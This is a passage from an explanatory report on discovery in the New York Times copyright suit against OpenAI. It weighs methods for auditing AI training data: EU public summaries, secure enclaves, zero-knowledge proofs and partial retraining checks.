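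The smaller sample was large enough for most purposes. If ChatGPT reproduced an article in one conversation out of 100,000, a random sample of 20 million would contain about 200 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 14%. A sample of 120 million would narrow that to about 6%. The larger sample would matter more for checking whether ChatGPT had reproduced a particular article.

OpenAI had to de-identify the conversations before handing them over, by removing names and other details that point to a person. Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee who testified for the company, estimated in August 2025 that its software would need three to four weeks to process 20 million conversations. He expected one engineer to spend a fifth of that time on it, or about four working days.

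OpenAI (2025) told the court in November that this process was not designed to strip the conversations of confidential source code, medical details or financial information, which can be very private even if no one is named. In a letter two days earlier, the News Plaintiffs (2025) had called the privacy concern a pretext for withholding evidence.

Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample and refused to reconsider. In its appeal, OpenAI (2025) objected to handing over "20 million private ChatGPT user conversations". Sidney Stein, the judge in charge of the case, upheld the order on January 5, 2026, noting that users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI.

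OpenAI had already delivered a version in December, but an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions in it, or about 950 per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable". A version with fewer redactions arrived on January 22, 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence and more than five months after Monaco's estimate. The publishers say the remaining redactions hide some of their own names and web domains, which are obvious search terms.

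They also doubt that the sample is representative. News Plaintiffs (2026) say that OpenAI replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it kept deleting logs after Wang's order, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. OpenAI's choice of substitutes may not have changed the results much, but nobody can check this against the deleted conversations.

### What OpenAI could already search

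In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She put off deciding whether to punish OpenAI.

She also ordered Monaco to testify again, because he had been badly prepared the first time and OpenAI's lawyers had obstructed the questioning. According to the publishers, he revealed in April that OpenAI had assembled 78 million de-identified conversations by June 2023, before the lawsuit began. They say OpenAI had also built tools to look for their articles in its training data and in ChatGPT's answers, as part of an internal effort called Project Giraffe. Many details are blacked out in the public filing, and the court has not adopted this account as fact.

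On July 9 the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, treat it as established that ChatGPT substantially and systematically reproduced their work, tell the jury so, and make OpenAI pay some of their costs. *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) describes the motion as an escalation in a case that could shape the future of a struggling news industry.

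OpenAI replied that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case. It said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars providing evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). Searching 78 million prepared conversations is easier than searching tens of billions of compressed ones, so OpenAI's statements about the full logs may have been accurate. But if the publishers are right about the prepared set, OpenAI let them and the judge spend months designing a sample without mentioning that it had a larger one ready.

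In May OpenAI said that the 78 million conversations had been on the machine it provided for inspecting the training data since April 2025. The publishers find this hard to reconcile with OpenAI's long fight against producing the conversations. If OpenAI's statement is true, the publishers' inspectors had access to the evidence for more than a year without recognising it.

The court dismissed some of the Times's claims in August 2026, and supporters of fair use were still filing briefs on October 30. As far as is publicly known, the court has not yet ruled on the sanctions or on whether the training was fair use.

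### What a regulator would face

The publishers knew exactly what they were looking for, an advantage a regulator would often lack. They gave OpenAI the titles, authors, web addresses and full text of their articles. A data protection authority looking for medical records has no such list, so it would have to use classifiers or a search by meaning. Under terms like OpenAI's, its staff would have to read most of the results, including false alarms, in the company's secure room.

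The inspection also depended on OpenAI at every step. The company decided which files counted as the relevant training data, described their layout, built the machines and supplied the engineers who fixed them. The agreement let the publishers ask for additional data that was "disclosed or discovered", but they first had to learn that it existed. An inspector could look for missing datasets by comparing the directory with records of training runs, but would need access to those records as well as the data.

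A court can order such a company to preserve evidence. It can also question a named employee under oath and make the employee come back if the answers are poor. If evidence disappears, the court can let a jury assume that it was unfavourable to the company. A court can also order a company to hand over training data, and Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that one ordered an AI developer to do so in a separate case. The EU AI Office, by contrast, has no explicit right even to question employees.

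In a lawsuit, the company's opponent also pays for most of the work. The publishers say at least 14 motions, 11 hearings and six settlement conferences were necessary because of OpenAI. A regulator would have to use its own budget to pay lawyers and experts for disputes like this with several companies at once.

Lawsuits have drawbacks as audits, however. This one has taken almost three years. It concerns only the plaintiffs' works, and the court's confidentiality rules allow only lawyers, experts and a few other authorised people to see the training data. The public has learned that the data contains millions of the publishers' works but cannot find out what else is in it.

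### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires a public summary of training content, which follows a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. Learning about a company's data from this summary takes far fewer resources than an inspection.

The provider states the types of data, such as text or images, and their approximate size. It names the large public datasets it used and says whether it licensed data from rightsholders, bought other private datasets, or used its customers' data or text written by other AI models. It must also describe how it respected website owners' objections to the use of their content and how it removed illegal material.

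For data collected from the web, the provider names its crawlers (the programs that copied the pages), states when they collected the data and lists the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Under the 10% rule, a provider that collected from ten million domains would leave nine million unnamed, which could include many small newspapers and personal websites.

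The size bands are also broad. The middle band for text runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens, so the largest dataset in it can be 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

Outsiders can check some of the summary. A website owner can compare the named crawlers and dates with the site's visitor records. If a crawler visited after the stated period, or despite an instruction to stay away, the summary may be wrong. Researchers can also download any public dataset on the list and audit it, as others did with LAION-5B. But the Times could not learn from a summary which of its articles a company had used, or how many, and no one can tell from the summary alone whether the provider left out a dataset.

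The AI Office is not expected to close this gap routinely. Recital 108 of the AI Act says the Office should check whether providers have met the duty, without assessing the training data work by work for copyright. The summary is most useful for deciding where to look more closely.

### Secure computing environments

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argued in a 2025 position paper that outside evaluation has to keep the evaluator's tests secret as well as the company's model and data. The OpenAI inspection protected the company's data well, but the publishers had to run their searches on OpenAI's machines and could not encrypt their notes.

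A secure enclave is a part of a computer whose processor keeps the memory encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The processor also issues a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program it is running. For a copyright audit, both sides would first inspect the search program. OpenAI would then load its training data into the enclave, and the publishers would load their articles. The program would release only the list of matches, and neither side would see the other's files.

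This is practical for large models. In 2024 benchmarks on Nvidia's H100 chips, running language models of up to 70 billion parameters in the protected mode usually slowed them by less than 10%, mostly because moving encrypted data on and off the chip takes time. The slowdown would be different for searching text, which moves far more data for each calculation.

The auditor still has to trust the chip's maker and the program. Physical attacks are also a serious concern because the company may own the machine. In October 2025, researchers including teams at Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail. It allows someone with physical access to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected systems, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. An attacker could use those keys to forge attestations. A regulator could reduce this risk by keeping the machine in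 a building the company does not control.

Even a perfect enclave searches only the data the company loads into it. If OpenAI left out a dataset, the attestation would correctly identify the search program, but the result would be incomplete.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data that went into it. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used such proofs for AI audits in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024). Their system, ZkAudit, has three steps:

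1. The company publishes a commitment to its dataset and another to its model's weights. A commitment works like a sealed fingerprint, because it reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match if the company changed them.
2. The company publishes a proof that training on the committed dataset produced the committed weights.
3. An auditor asks a question, such as whether the dataset contains a certain image. The company calculates the answer privately and publishes it with a proof that the calculation was correct.

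The second step would catch a company that showed auditors a clean dataset but trained on a different one. It also takes by far the most computation, because the proof has to cover every calculation in the training. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues made it work for simple recommender systems and image classifiers.

In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues timed proofs of training for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Proving one training step on 16 images took about 15 minutes, although anyone could check the finished proof in a fraction of a second. At that rate, proving one pass through a modest dataset of 50,000 images would take more than a month.

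Proving that a finished model produced a certain output is feasible for much larger models. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports proofs for language models with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes per run. That could be fast enough for an auditor to confirm that a few hundred test answers came from the committed model, but it is far too slow for training. If each proof covered 2,000 tokens, five trillion tokens would take the same hardware about 70,000 years, and training requires more calculation per token than running a model.

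A proof also doesn't show that the committed data is in its original form. A company could slightly alter every copyrighted image before committing to the dataset, so that an exact search would correctly find no matches. Proving the result of a search that tolerates small changes requires more computation. Unless the company also proves that its public service runs the committed model, customers may be using a different one.

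### Checking part of the training

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a less demanding method in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The company saves copies of the model at intervals during training and records the order in which it used the data. An auditor repeats the training for some of the intervals and checks whether each result matches the next saved copy. The auditor can also test whether each copy does unusually well on the data the company says it was just trained on, since models tend to do better on recent examples for a while.

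Repeating 1% of a training run takes about 1% of the original computing power. That is affordable for small models, but it could cost a regulator more than $1 million for a frontier model that cost over $100 million to train. The experiments used models about the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The auditor also has to see the data and the saved copies, or run the check in a secure enclave.

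All these checks would be easier if companies committed to their datasets at the time of training by recording a fingerprint of each one. Computing a fingerprint of 300 terabytes takes one pass through the data, and the result can be as short as 32 bytes. With a fingerprint from each OpenAI training run, the publishers could have confirmed that the files on the inspection machine were the ones OpenAI had fingerprinted, without relying on its lawyers' description. To detect a dataset OpenAI had never fingerprinted, they would still have needed the saved copies of the model or OpenAI's accounts of how much computing power training used.
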